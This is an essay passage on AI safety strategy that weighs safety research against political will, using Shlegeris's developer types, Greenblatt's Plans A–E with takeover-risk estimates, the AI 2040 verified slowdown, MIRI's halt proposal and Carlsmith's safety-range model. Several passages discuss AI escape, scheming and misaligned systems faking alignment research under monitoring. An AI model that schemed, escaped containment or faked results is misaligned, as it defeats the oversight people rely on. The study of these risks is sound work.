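A developer that will accept a 5% slowdown adopts A and B, which remove 11 points of risk. If research reduces the slowdown from C to 3%, the developer adopts A and C instead, which remove 14 points without slowing it any more than before. A developer that won't accept any slowdown adopts none of the measures in either case, so the research has no effect on the risk.

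Other limits give other answers:

| Largest slowdown the developer accepts | Risk removed before the research | Risk removed after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2% | 6 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| 5% | 11 points | 14 points | 3 points |
| 8% | 11 points | 19 points | 8 points |
| 12% | 14 points | 19 points | 5 points |
| 15% | 19 points | 19 points | 0 points |

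The research removes the most risk when the developer's limit is 8%, because the developer can now use all three measures without exceeding that limit. It removes none when the limit is 2%, because C still requires giving up too much, or when the limit is 15%, because that developer was already using all three. Reducing what developers must give up to use existing measures therefore helps most when their limit is in the middle of the range. A very careful developer would benefit more from new measures.

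Research can also make it more valuable to persuade a developer to give up more for safety. Before the research, raising the developer's limit from 5% to 8% achieves nothing, because every better combination requires giving up more than 8%. After the research, the same increase lowers the risk by another 5 points.

### Careful developers and hurried ones

The menu is based on the assumption that the developer's limit stays the same when safety requires giving up less. That may be wrong for the most careful developer in Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025). This developer won't use a system without a strong case that it is safe. It wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safety measures. Shlegeris doubts that competition will allow this much caution.

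A developer like this has a standard to meet. If it had to remove 14 points of risk, it would adopt measures A and C with or without the research, but the research would cut its slowdown from 12% to 5%. Its own system would be no safer, but total risk might still fall if the time saved kept it ahead of a careless rival. If the standard were 25 points, all three measures together would fall short, and the developer would have to wait until someone invented another measure.

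Shlegeris also describes a reasonable developer in a hurry, which shares the values and beliefs of the people who want it to be safe but can't take as long as it would like. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. For this case, he suggests defining safety as the chance that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one.

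Slowing down also carries a risk. Suppose each 1% of slowdown adds one point of risk from competitors. The developer adopts A and B, which together remove 11 points and add 5. It rejects C, which would remove 8 points and add 10. If research cuts the slowdown from C to 3%, the developer adopts all three measures, which together remove 19 points and add 8. The research therefore increases the net reduction in risk by 5 points, from 6 to 11.

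Before the research, pressing this developer to sacrifice more would have backfired, because adopting C would have raised total risk by 2 points. Evidence might have helped, though. If a study had shown that C removes 12 points of risk instead of 8, the developer would have adopted it even though it required the same sacrifice. Shlegeris gives the example of learning how likely AI systems are to scheme, or secretly work against the people in charge of them. If scheming turned out to be likely, a reasonable developer would accept more delay to guard against it.

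Shlegeris also concludes that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, making a reasonable developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. He thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. The argument also holds only if the developer is as reasonable as it believes it is.

Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer is reasonable but rushed or doesn't care enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, he said developers carry on either because they have not really absorbed the danger or because they feel trapped in a race against people they consider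 less responsible. Better evidence of danger should help more in the first case, and less burdensome safeguards or a rule that applies to all developers should help more in the second.

### Ten concerned employees

Shlegeris's unreasonable developer is bad at putting safety measures in place and unwilling to make much effort. He imagines ten employees who are seriously worried about misaligned AI, while the rest pay lip service to the danger. The company lets people start projects without much permission, and the ten can continue as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Plan D in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes a similar team.

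The ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures also have to demand very little of their colleagues, who will get rid of anything that makes their own work harder. The measures can be complicated as long as only the ten have to deal with the complexity.

For these employees, whether a measure fits within the small slowdown they can impose matters more than how much risk it removes. If they could impose only a 1% slowdown, reducing the slowdown from C from 10% to 3% would not help them, but reducing the slowdown from A from 2% to 1% would remove 6 points of risk. The ten might not have to argue for a measure that also improves the product, as one reader suggested.

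Shlegeris expects far more people outside such a company than inside to be worried about AI, so he wants outsiders to do research that the ten can use inside the company. If the careless company is the clear leader, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risk from their own systems. If it is level with several others, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, because people elsewhere can do the research that benefits everyone.

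This affects where one more safety researcher is most useful. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, although he says it depends on the person's skills. He thinks an extra person adds much less at Anthropic, where many others would already try to implement reasonable measures. On this view, the first few safety staff at a careless company could matter more than another hundred at a careful one, provided the company lets them do some safety work.

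### Would the company let them?

Several readers thought Shlegeris had overestimated what the ten could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure disrupts someone else's work, since even getting information means bothering other people for it. The reader later accepted that some measures might cause only small disruptions.

The same reader doubted the 3%, because ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1% of the computing power, and would probably get less, since the company cares less about their work than about everyone else's. The reader guessed 0.3%, but thought that would still be enough for some useful research. The reader disagreed more about who the ten would be. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill, which ten safety researchers picked at random might not have.

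OpenAI's record supports the doubts about computing power. It promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in 2024 and said the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team. If a public promise from the company's leaders wasn't enough to secure computing power, ten employees without one can't count on 3%.

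Companies might also keep their teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move their most important work into a small secret group. A careless company could block publication of evidence that makes it look bad.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni said he believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI denied this, saying in a statement quoted in the Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a more serious breach than their public letter described.

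It isn't clear from the public record who is right, but the dispute bears on a weakness in the plan for the ten, which is that outsiders can help them only if some information leaves the company. Korbak said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and Balesni had been working with other companies on a shared safety commitment. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now be more cautious about working with outsiders.

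The largest companies, however, have far more than ten worried employees. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by employees of AI companies, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and only 18 elsewhere. Signing a statement is much easier than getting a safeguard adopted, and the counts partly reflect the size of each company. Still, they suggest that concerned employees may be scarcest at the companies where Shlegeris most wants them.

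### When pressure rewards the wrong measures

The menu can work even if the developer cares little about catastrophe. If valuable employees threaten to quit, the developer may agree to changes up to some total cost. The employees then pick the changes that remove the most risk for that cost. They can also check whether the developer keeps its word, because they work there.

Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy them while giving up as little as possible. Suppose the public has heard only of B and of a fourth measure, D, which removes 1 point of risk for a 2% slowdown. A developer with a 5% limit takes B and D. It accepts the same slowdown as before but removes 6 points of risk instead of 11. Reducing the slowdown from C now achieves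 nothing unless the public also learns about C.

Outside experts who assess a company's risks can also distort its choices, because they have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Laws that require particular measures have other problems. Legislators must choose the measures in advance, inspectors need a way to check them, and companies will lobby to change them.

A law could in principle avoid this by capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover and letting each company choose the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris thinks this is unlikely to work because he expects companies to impose a risk of roughly 10% or 20% a year. A government that believed those numbers would do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a company claimed to meet a low cap, he would almost certainly conclude that its risk assessment was wrong. This objection depends heavily on his estimate, which is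 far above what most surveyed experts expect. If the true risk is much lower, an honest company could meet a strict cap, though it would still be difficult to prove that it had.

So in these situations he would judge a measure partly by how hard it is to get a company to adopt it. The loss of usefulness is one obstacle, but it may matter less than whether people understand the measure, whether an influential group likes it and whether anyone can verify it. This changes which research is worth doing, because a technique that outsiders can test, and that still works when a company adopts it reluctantly, could reduce more risk than one that sacrifices less usefulness but depends on the company's good faith.

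### Asking for larger sacrifices

In *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), Shlegeris wrote that he spent most of his time on fairly cheap measures that companies could adopt, while others campaigned for costly restrictions on AI. By June 2026, he had become less keen on relying on a few insiders and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He still thought insiders using cheap techniques were reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction. But he worried that taking the companies' point of view had made him think too much about what people can do with weak influence, and too little about how to change companies' behaviour substantially.

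In the menu, a larger sacrifice is valuable if the developer starts near zero. Raising its limit from 0% to 2% removes 6 points of risk, twice what the research removed at a limit of 5%. It is less clear whether pressure can move a real company that far. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He credits employees who want to do the right thing, and companies' fear of losing them.

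Employees can overrule a board when nearly all of them agree. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. The board's attempt to remove him failed. But the episode doesn't suggest that staff would overrule a board for the sake of safety. Transformer noted that several of the most safety-minded employees, including Leike, appeared not to have signed.

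Wiblin describes a more modest example, a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting. He thought the draft would have made it extremely hard for governments to stop a company from doing something catastrophically dangerous. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. By Wiblin's account, the company was willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms, but not to let them halt the training or use of a model, which was the power he cared about most.

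## Risk estimates for five levels of political will

Governments can change what every company does, unlike pressure from staff and the public on a single company. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes five plans for responding to AI risk, ranging from close international cooperation to almost no effort, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover under each. He sorts the plans by political will, meaning how much developers and governments are willing to give up to reduce the danger.

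### Five plans

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years of slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the purpose | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly isn't interested | A little of the company's computing power |
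| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Under Plan C, the company tries to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangements are improvised. Under Plan D, the team has the same goal but far fewer resources. Under Plan E, there is hardly any safety effort to improve, so the main task is to increase political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgments, though he has a good forecasting record. He came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI progress, as thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But doing well in that contest meant predicting what AI systems would be able to do within a year, which is different from predicting whether they will take over.

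The 68-point gap between Plans A and E may also overstate what political will achieves. Governments that agreed to a ten-year slowdown would probably have seen frightening evidence first, and that evidence would make companies more careful even without an agreement. A campaign that produced the agreement without the evidence might reduce the risk by less.

### Adding up the plans

The five plans can serve as the regimes in the formula for total risk. The example below uses Greenblatt's figures for Plans A and E. The other inputs are invented, so the total is not his forecast.

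| Plan | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | 6.0 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | 20.0 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 43.2 points |

Suppose a campaign persuades some companies to take safety more seriously, which moves 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C. Total risk falls by $0.05\times(50-30)=1$ point. If research instead cuts the risk within Plans C and D by a tenth, total risk falls by $0.1\times(6+20)=2.6$ points. The campaign would have to move 13 points of probability to match that.

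The result doesn't depend much on the invented risk figures. If the risk were 20% under Plan C and 60% under Plan D, the campaign would lower the risk by 2 percentage points and the research would lower it by 2.8.

This helps explain why Greenblatt thinks effort should go mainly to Plans C and D, and why he considers the staff and leaders of AI companies so important. In the example, these two plans account for 60% of the probability and 60% of the risk, and each includes someone who would use the research. Research that made Plan A perfectly safe would lower the total risk by only 0.7 percentage points. Plan E carries plenty of risk, but nobody under that plan would act on the findings.

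### What would reverse the conclusion

The comparison so far ignores how hard each change is to achieve. Cutting the risk by 10% through research may be difficult. Under the career calculator's guess that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the risk, a 10% cut would take about two doublings, or three times as much new work as the field has done so far. If research cut the risk in Plans C and D by less than about 4%, the campaign would be better.

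A more ambitious campaign would also do better. By Greenblatt's estimates for the two plans, moving 5 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers total risk by 3.4 points. Moving about 6 points from Plan D to Plan A would lower risk as much as the research does. Someone who thinks a frightening accident could make governments change course within months may therefore prefer to prepare for Plan A, even if it is unlikely today.

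Plan E could also be more likely than the example assumes, because companies that seem to belong in Plan D might ignore their safety teams completely. Research meant for those teams would then achieve nothing until someone changed the companies' attitude.

Research and political will can also affect each other's value. If research cuts the risk by a tenth in both Plans C and D, the gap in risk between them shrinks from 20 points to 18, and moving probability from D to C becomes slightly less valuable. But a company in Plan C has several months to apply new methods, while the team in Plan D may lack the computing power for most of them. If research cut the risk by 15% in Plan C and 5% in Plan D, the gap would grow to 22 points, and moving probability from D to C would become more valuable.

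### A slowdown that both sides can check

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A with Greenblatt among its authors. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the central proposal a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly while the two governments check what is happening in each other's territory. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Axios that the aim was to spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

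The checks depend on computer chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. The two governments could therefore order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they comply. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, which the scenario estimates would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could monitor the other's work. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

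In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace. They pause mid-decade, once AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. Safety at this stage rests mainly on guarded data centres that the systems can't escape from, and on AI systems from other companies and countries that watch everything they do. Nobody has to prove yet that the systems have the right aims. Vast numbers of them then work on alignment, and the pause can continue if they don't succeed.

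Alexander expects AI systems to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work during the slowdown. The career calculator put the whole human field's output before advanced AI at about 15,000 researcher-years, so reaching ten billion would take more than 19 further doublings. If each doubling removed 5–10% of the remaining risk, they would remove 63–87% of it in total, and a risk of 75% would fall to between 28% and 10%. This extrapolates a guess about human researchers far beyond the amount of work it was made for, but it does suggest that much of the slowdown's value comes from the research that AI systems do during it.

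Human research would matter mostly at the beginning. If the first expert-level systems had bad aims, they might produce alignment work that looked good but didn't help, so researchers need ways to contain such systems and detect faked results. A small advance in either area could determine whether billions of researcher-years of AI work are useful.

Alexander gives several reasons not to slow down further. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually build something dangerous, although the authors think this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system might one day run on equipment that is easy to hide. AI could also help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, which remain a threat during the delay.

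### How likely it is, and how safe

Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual authors gave the scenario a 3–15% chance of happening. They have also given a 5–20% chance to something like it, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate.

Kokotajlo estimates that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of a total catastrophe. This isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7%, which is the chance of an AI takeover, because a catastrophe could take other forms.

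The authors also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. For the overall risk to be 15%, the risk after such a failure can be at most about 31%, even if there is no risk while the agreement holds. If failures returned the risk to 75%, they alone would contribute 36 percentage points. The 15% estimate therefore requires that most failures be partial or temporary, or that much of the safety work be finished before they happen.

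In this scenario, to limit the damage if the agreement collapsed, the United States would build new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China would build in places such as Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's new data centres without attacking its territory. If they did, they could resume racing only with roughly the computing power that existed before the agreement.

### A cap on each company's risk

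The worked example is simpler than the full scenario. It has three leading companies and a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The government then requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets the maximum allowed. This rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports these figures and uses them to set up a model of the race.

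If the three companies carry equal and independent risks, a total risk of 75% means 37% each, and a total of 40% means about 16% each. Such a cap would have to be about 2.4% per company to lower the total to the 7% of Greenblatt's Plan A.

Assessors would find these limits hard to enforce. They may be able to tell a 16% risk from a 37% risk when one company has obvious problems, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a new system's risk is 2.4% rather than 5%. Research into better methods for estimating risk would make stricter caps possible. Shlegeris's doubt that a government would settle for a risk cap applies here too.

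The 75% in the example matches Greenblatt's figure for Plan E, but this is weak evidence for either number because he also helped write *AI 2040*. The size of the reduction matters more for a political strategy. If the government's adoption of the rule cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, a drop of 35 percentage points, then each percentage point added to the chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points.

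### Would either country sign?

Friedman thinks the scenario wrongly assumes that because both countries face a common danger, they would accept the same deal. Chinese companies would get time to catch up and access to American algorithms. These terms would attract China, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a clear American lead, China would see it as a way to hold the country back. Monitoring can detect violations, but governments would still need a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes.

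He also doubts that either government could do its part. The American president would need to direct private companies, Congress and the courts, while the Chinese Communist Party would need to allow independent inspections of sensitive sites. He would rather start with narrow measures, such as crisis hotlines and inspections of a few declared data centres.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that the scenario explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but gives no procedure for settling ordinary disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents argue until China gives in. Leaders might hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy if disputes are settled this way. The critic also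 thinks China may not fear being left behind, because it was perhaps only eight months behind in AI and was ahead in batteries, robots and much else. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

Other opponents think the slowdown is unnecessary. Semafor reports criticism from people who want AI to advance quickly and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he isn't against growth, but that people can only enjoy it if they avoid the risks. In the scenario, the world economy at times roughly doubles every year. The public would therefore lose far less from this kind of slowdown than the word suggests, although AI companies and their investors might still lose heavily at first.

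### Critics who want a longer halt

Several people who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario didn't go far enough. One worried that if researchers can publish freely, someone may find an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous system runs on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres useless. This reader wanted legal limits on sharing new methods, whereas the scenario requires companies to make their research public. Kokotajlo's team thought such limits could help, but would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems were safe.

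Another reader asked why governments with so much political will wouldn't dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. Rebuilding it would take 10–20 years, so the collapse of an agreement would be much less dangerous. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. An overworked American agency slowly realises that the method also makes AI systems smarter and perhaps more deceptive, but by then companies elsewhere have copied it. The reader thought governments would know how to control chip factories because they are large physical objects.

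One author replied that this might be at least as good as their own plan, but worried mainly that a secret project would gain a bigger advantage in a world without other advanced AI. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that it would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out.

The scenario presents a longer shutdown, Plan S, as a serious alternative, but is less clear about how the extra decades would be used. Some readers want to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that humanity is better prepared to build AI. Kokotajlo doubts that this would happen widely within 30 years, and isn't sure that more intelligent people would be less inclined to race.

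### Four scenarios and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also favour a halt. They work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which began with technical research on alignment but moved towards policy and public communication from 2023. They compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
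- In the US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide.
- In Light-Touch, private companies lead, with little regulation, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

They rate each scenario for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
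|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, just as the percentages are Greenblatt's, but the ratings also cover risks other than takeover. A national project could keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and still lead to war or dictatorship. Counting only takeover would leave out part of the case for a halt, as well as the danger that the institutions enforcing the halt would become oppressive.

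The most important ratings for safety research are the high ratings for loss of control that Barnett and Scher give to both Light-Touch and a national project. The national project gets this rating even though the American government would be in charge, as in Greenblatt's Plan B, and could require safeguards throughout the project. Barnett and Scher think researchers barely understand how AI systems work and have no robust way to steer them. Learning enough to resume development safely could take decades, so a lead of one to three years wouldn't be nearly long enough. On this view, safety research is still necessary, and a halt would give it enough time to succeed.

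Governments could build the ability to halt AI development now and decide later whether to use it, which requires less agreement about the danger than a halt does. Even people who expect alignment to be easy might want governments to be able to stop AI development in an emergency, and the monitoring needed for this would also help against terrorism.

### Hard problems and unlikely agreements

Greenblatt recommends Plan A as the best outcome but thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, because Plan A may be one of the least likely plans even if it is the safest. His co-authors seem to reason similarly. AI Futures Project's supplement on aligning AI systems assumes the short lead of Plan C, even though the main scenario allows a decade.

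The disagreement with MIRI is mainly about how hard alignment is. In the invented example, a research programme that cuts the risk in Plans C and D by 10% is worth as much as moving 6 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. If alignment is so hard that the same programme cuts the risk by only 1%, it is worth only 0.6 points. An advocate who thinks a campaign of similar cost could move 2 points would choose research in the first case and the campaign in the second.

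People who expect alignment to take decades also see less difference between the plans that allow only months or years. If Plans C and D both had a 95% risk, moving probability from D to C would not change total risk, while each percentage point moved from either to Plan A would lower it by 0.88 points. Kokotajlo is between these positions. He thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short, and even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone. But he thinks they could plausibly succeed in a few years with help from trustworthy AI systems.

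Friedman disagrees with *AI 2040* about restraint, and his objections would stand however long alignment took. If he is right that a grand bargain has almost no chance, campaigning for one could be worth less than even a small reduction in risk under Plans C and D. But the narrower agreements he supports might add months rather than years, which would hardly change the risk on MIRI's view of alignment.

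Some technical work is useful on either view because it makes restraint more likely. According to Friedman, the scenario's own assessment is that essential verification work, including physical inspection and monitoring on a large scale, either hasn't started or isn't on track. In the example, verification research that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower total risk by 0.43 percentage points, about a sixth of the reduction from the whole research programme for Plans C and D.

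## Safety research as a threshold that capabilities may overtake

Greenblatt's plans and MIRI's halt differ mainly in how much time they give safety research. More time helps only if AI would otherwise become dangerous before researchers learned to handle it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, pictures this with two levels. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, which depends on three factors:

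- Safety progress extends the range and makes it cheaper to develop AI safely.
- Risk evaluation shows where the limit of the range lies and whether the next system would cross it.
- Capability restraint keeps development inside the range, whether through one company's caution, an agreement or a law.

Carlsmith compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers can find the slime with a flashlight and melt it safely with a heat lamp, but they must also be able to stand still until it has melted.

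In this picture, the effect of safety research depends on the developer's restraint. A developer that never slows down avoids catastrophe only if its safety range grows at least as fast as its capabilities. A developer with perfect restraint and perfect risk evaluation never leaves that range, so more research can't make its AI any safer and only lets it build more capable AI sooner.

The shorter wait may still be valuable. Suppose some level of AI is ten years away at full speed, and the safety range starts level with the frontier but grows half as fast. A developer that always waits for the safety range to catch up needs 20 years to reach that level. If research raises the range's growth to 0.8 of full speed, the developer needs 12.5 years. Carlsmith assumes that existential risks unrelated to AI total 0.1% a year. At that rate, saving 7.5 years avoids about 0.75 percentage points of risk,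 provided the finished AI would end those other risks.

He calls this a toy model. Real capabilities don't lie on a single line, and real systems aren't simply safe or unsafe, though a developer could set the limit at whatever chance of failure it chose. Each developer also has its own frontier and range, so a careful developer can stay within its range while a rival goes beyond its own.

### How long a delay is worth

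Carlsmith argues for restraint because alignment may take longer than a race would allow. Someone who admits this possibility but rejects any serious slowdown is in effect planning for humanity to die if alignment turns out to be hard.

Even a perfectly enforced delay has a downside, because people keep dying and other existential risks remain. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure reflects the yearly existential risk from other causes, and the higher one reflects an average person's chance of dying in a given year, which he puts at 0.75%. Bostrom, considering only people alive today, uses 2.5% and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is rarely in their interest.

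How long to wait depends on how quickly research lowers the risk. Suppose launching an advanced AI today carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and each year of research removes a fixed fraction of what remains. If the AI would end the other dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it raises the overall chance of getting through safely. The best delay is then:

| Yearly risk while waiting | Research removes 10% of the risk a year | Research removes 5% a year |
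|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (humanity, Carlsmith) | 33 years | 54 years |
| 0.75% (individual, Carlsmith) | 14 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% (individual, Bostrom) | 4 years | none |

The 30%, 10% and 5% figures are invented. If research is slower, a longer delay is justified when waiting does little harm, but no delay is worthwhile when waiting does a lot of harm. Either way, a delay in which research achieves nothing only adds risk. Carlsmith therefore objects to standards for resuming development that don't depend on how fast the risk is falling, such as a formal proof of safety. He guesses that a well-coordinated world would wait several years.

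### The costs of enforcing restraint

A real slowdown could also fail or do harm. Carlsmith is especially unsure whether governments could stop better algorithms from spreading. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people and chips would be devoted to the research, or faster if AI did it. He thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts they would last for decades.

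Countries would also need a way to approve the next step once it was safe. Inspectors would have to examine the AI system closely, and each country would expect them to pass its secrets to rivals. Those secrets could help projects that were evading the agreement. Research that let inspectors check a system's safety without learning how to build it would make an agreement easier to accept.

Of the ways restraint could do harm, Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. No neutral body has that authority over rival countries, so an international slowdown may lead towards a single global project, or towards one country enforcing the rules through military dominance. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states, either by regulating only their own companies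 or by giving those states time to catch up. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of a particular slowdown even if a significant risk from misaligned AI remained.

### Less time at each level

Racing can also mean that developers have done less safety research by the time they reach a dangerous level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that each generation of AI systems can help with safety research only until a better one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation has half as long to help, so developers reach every later level having made less safety progress.

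People who favour racing reply that safety research depends on the most advanced systems. They say researchers need to study powerful systems, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over, and can also use them to do some of the research. Even if they are right, the argument can still hold, because a racing developer may know more about safety in 2030 than a slower one would, but less than the slower one would when each builds its first system capable of a takeover.

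A developer advancing capabilities twice as fast would have to do twice as much safety work each month to keep up. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to reduce safety work by drawing people and AI systems into work on capabilities.

The loss may be small, however. If each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the risk, which is the guess used in the career calculator, doing half as much research would raise a 40% risk to only about 42%. Halving the time matters much more if safety depends on finishing a particular piece of work before a particular system exists.

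Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop its release. The same applies to methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI. Most researchers expect these methods to work only up to a certain level of capability, so someone has to stop development before that level or replace the methods in time.

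### Would rivals hold back?

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world is about halfway between what the two countries want. Your country has a reason to rush if its rival will, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points in return for a better position if humanity survives.

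Whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at $w$. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, while mutual restraint is worth $0.9(1+w)/2$, which is more whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.11. So even a country that values its rival's victory at just over a ninth of its own would hold back if it trusted the rival to do so. But Carlsmith warns that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

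### The game

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether firms that care only about profit could hold back without a government making them, as several company leaders had just proposed. Their game has two firms, each of which can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. At full speed, a firm gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold rises by $g$ units a year, where $g$ is between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold.

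There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. If the firm pauses there, its existing AI remains unsafe until the threshold catches up.

If the firms' capabilities are $A_1$ and $A_2$, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

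$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}.$$

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by a proportion $\alpha$ a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate $r$, which is larger than $\alpha-\beta$.

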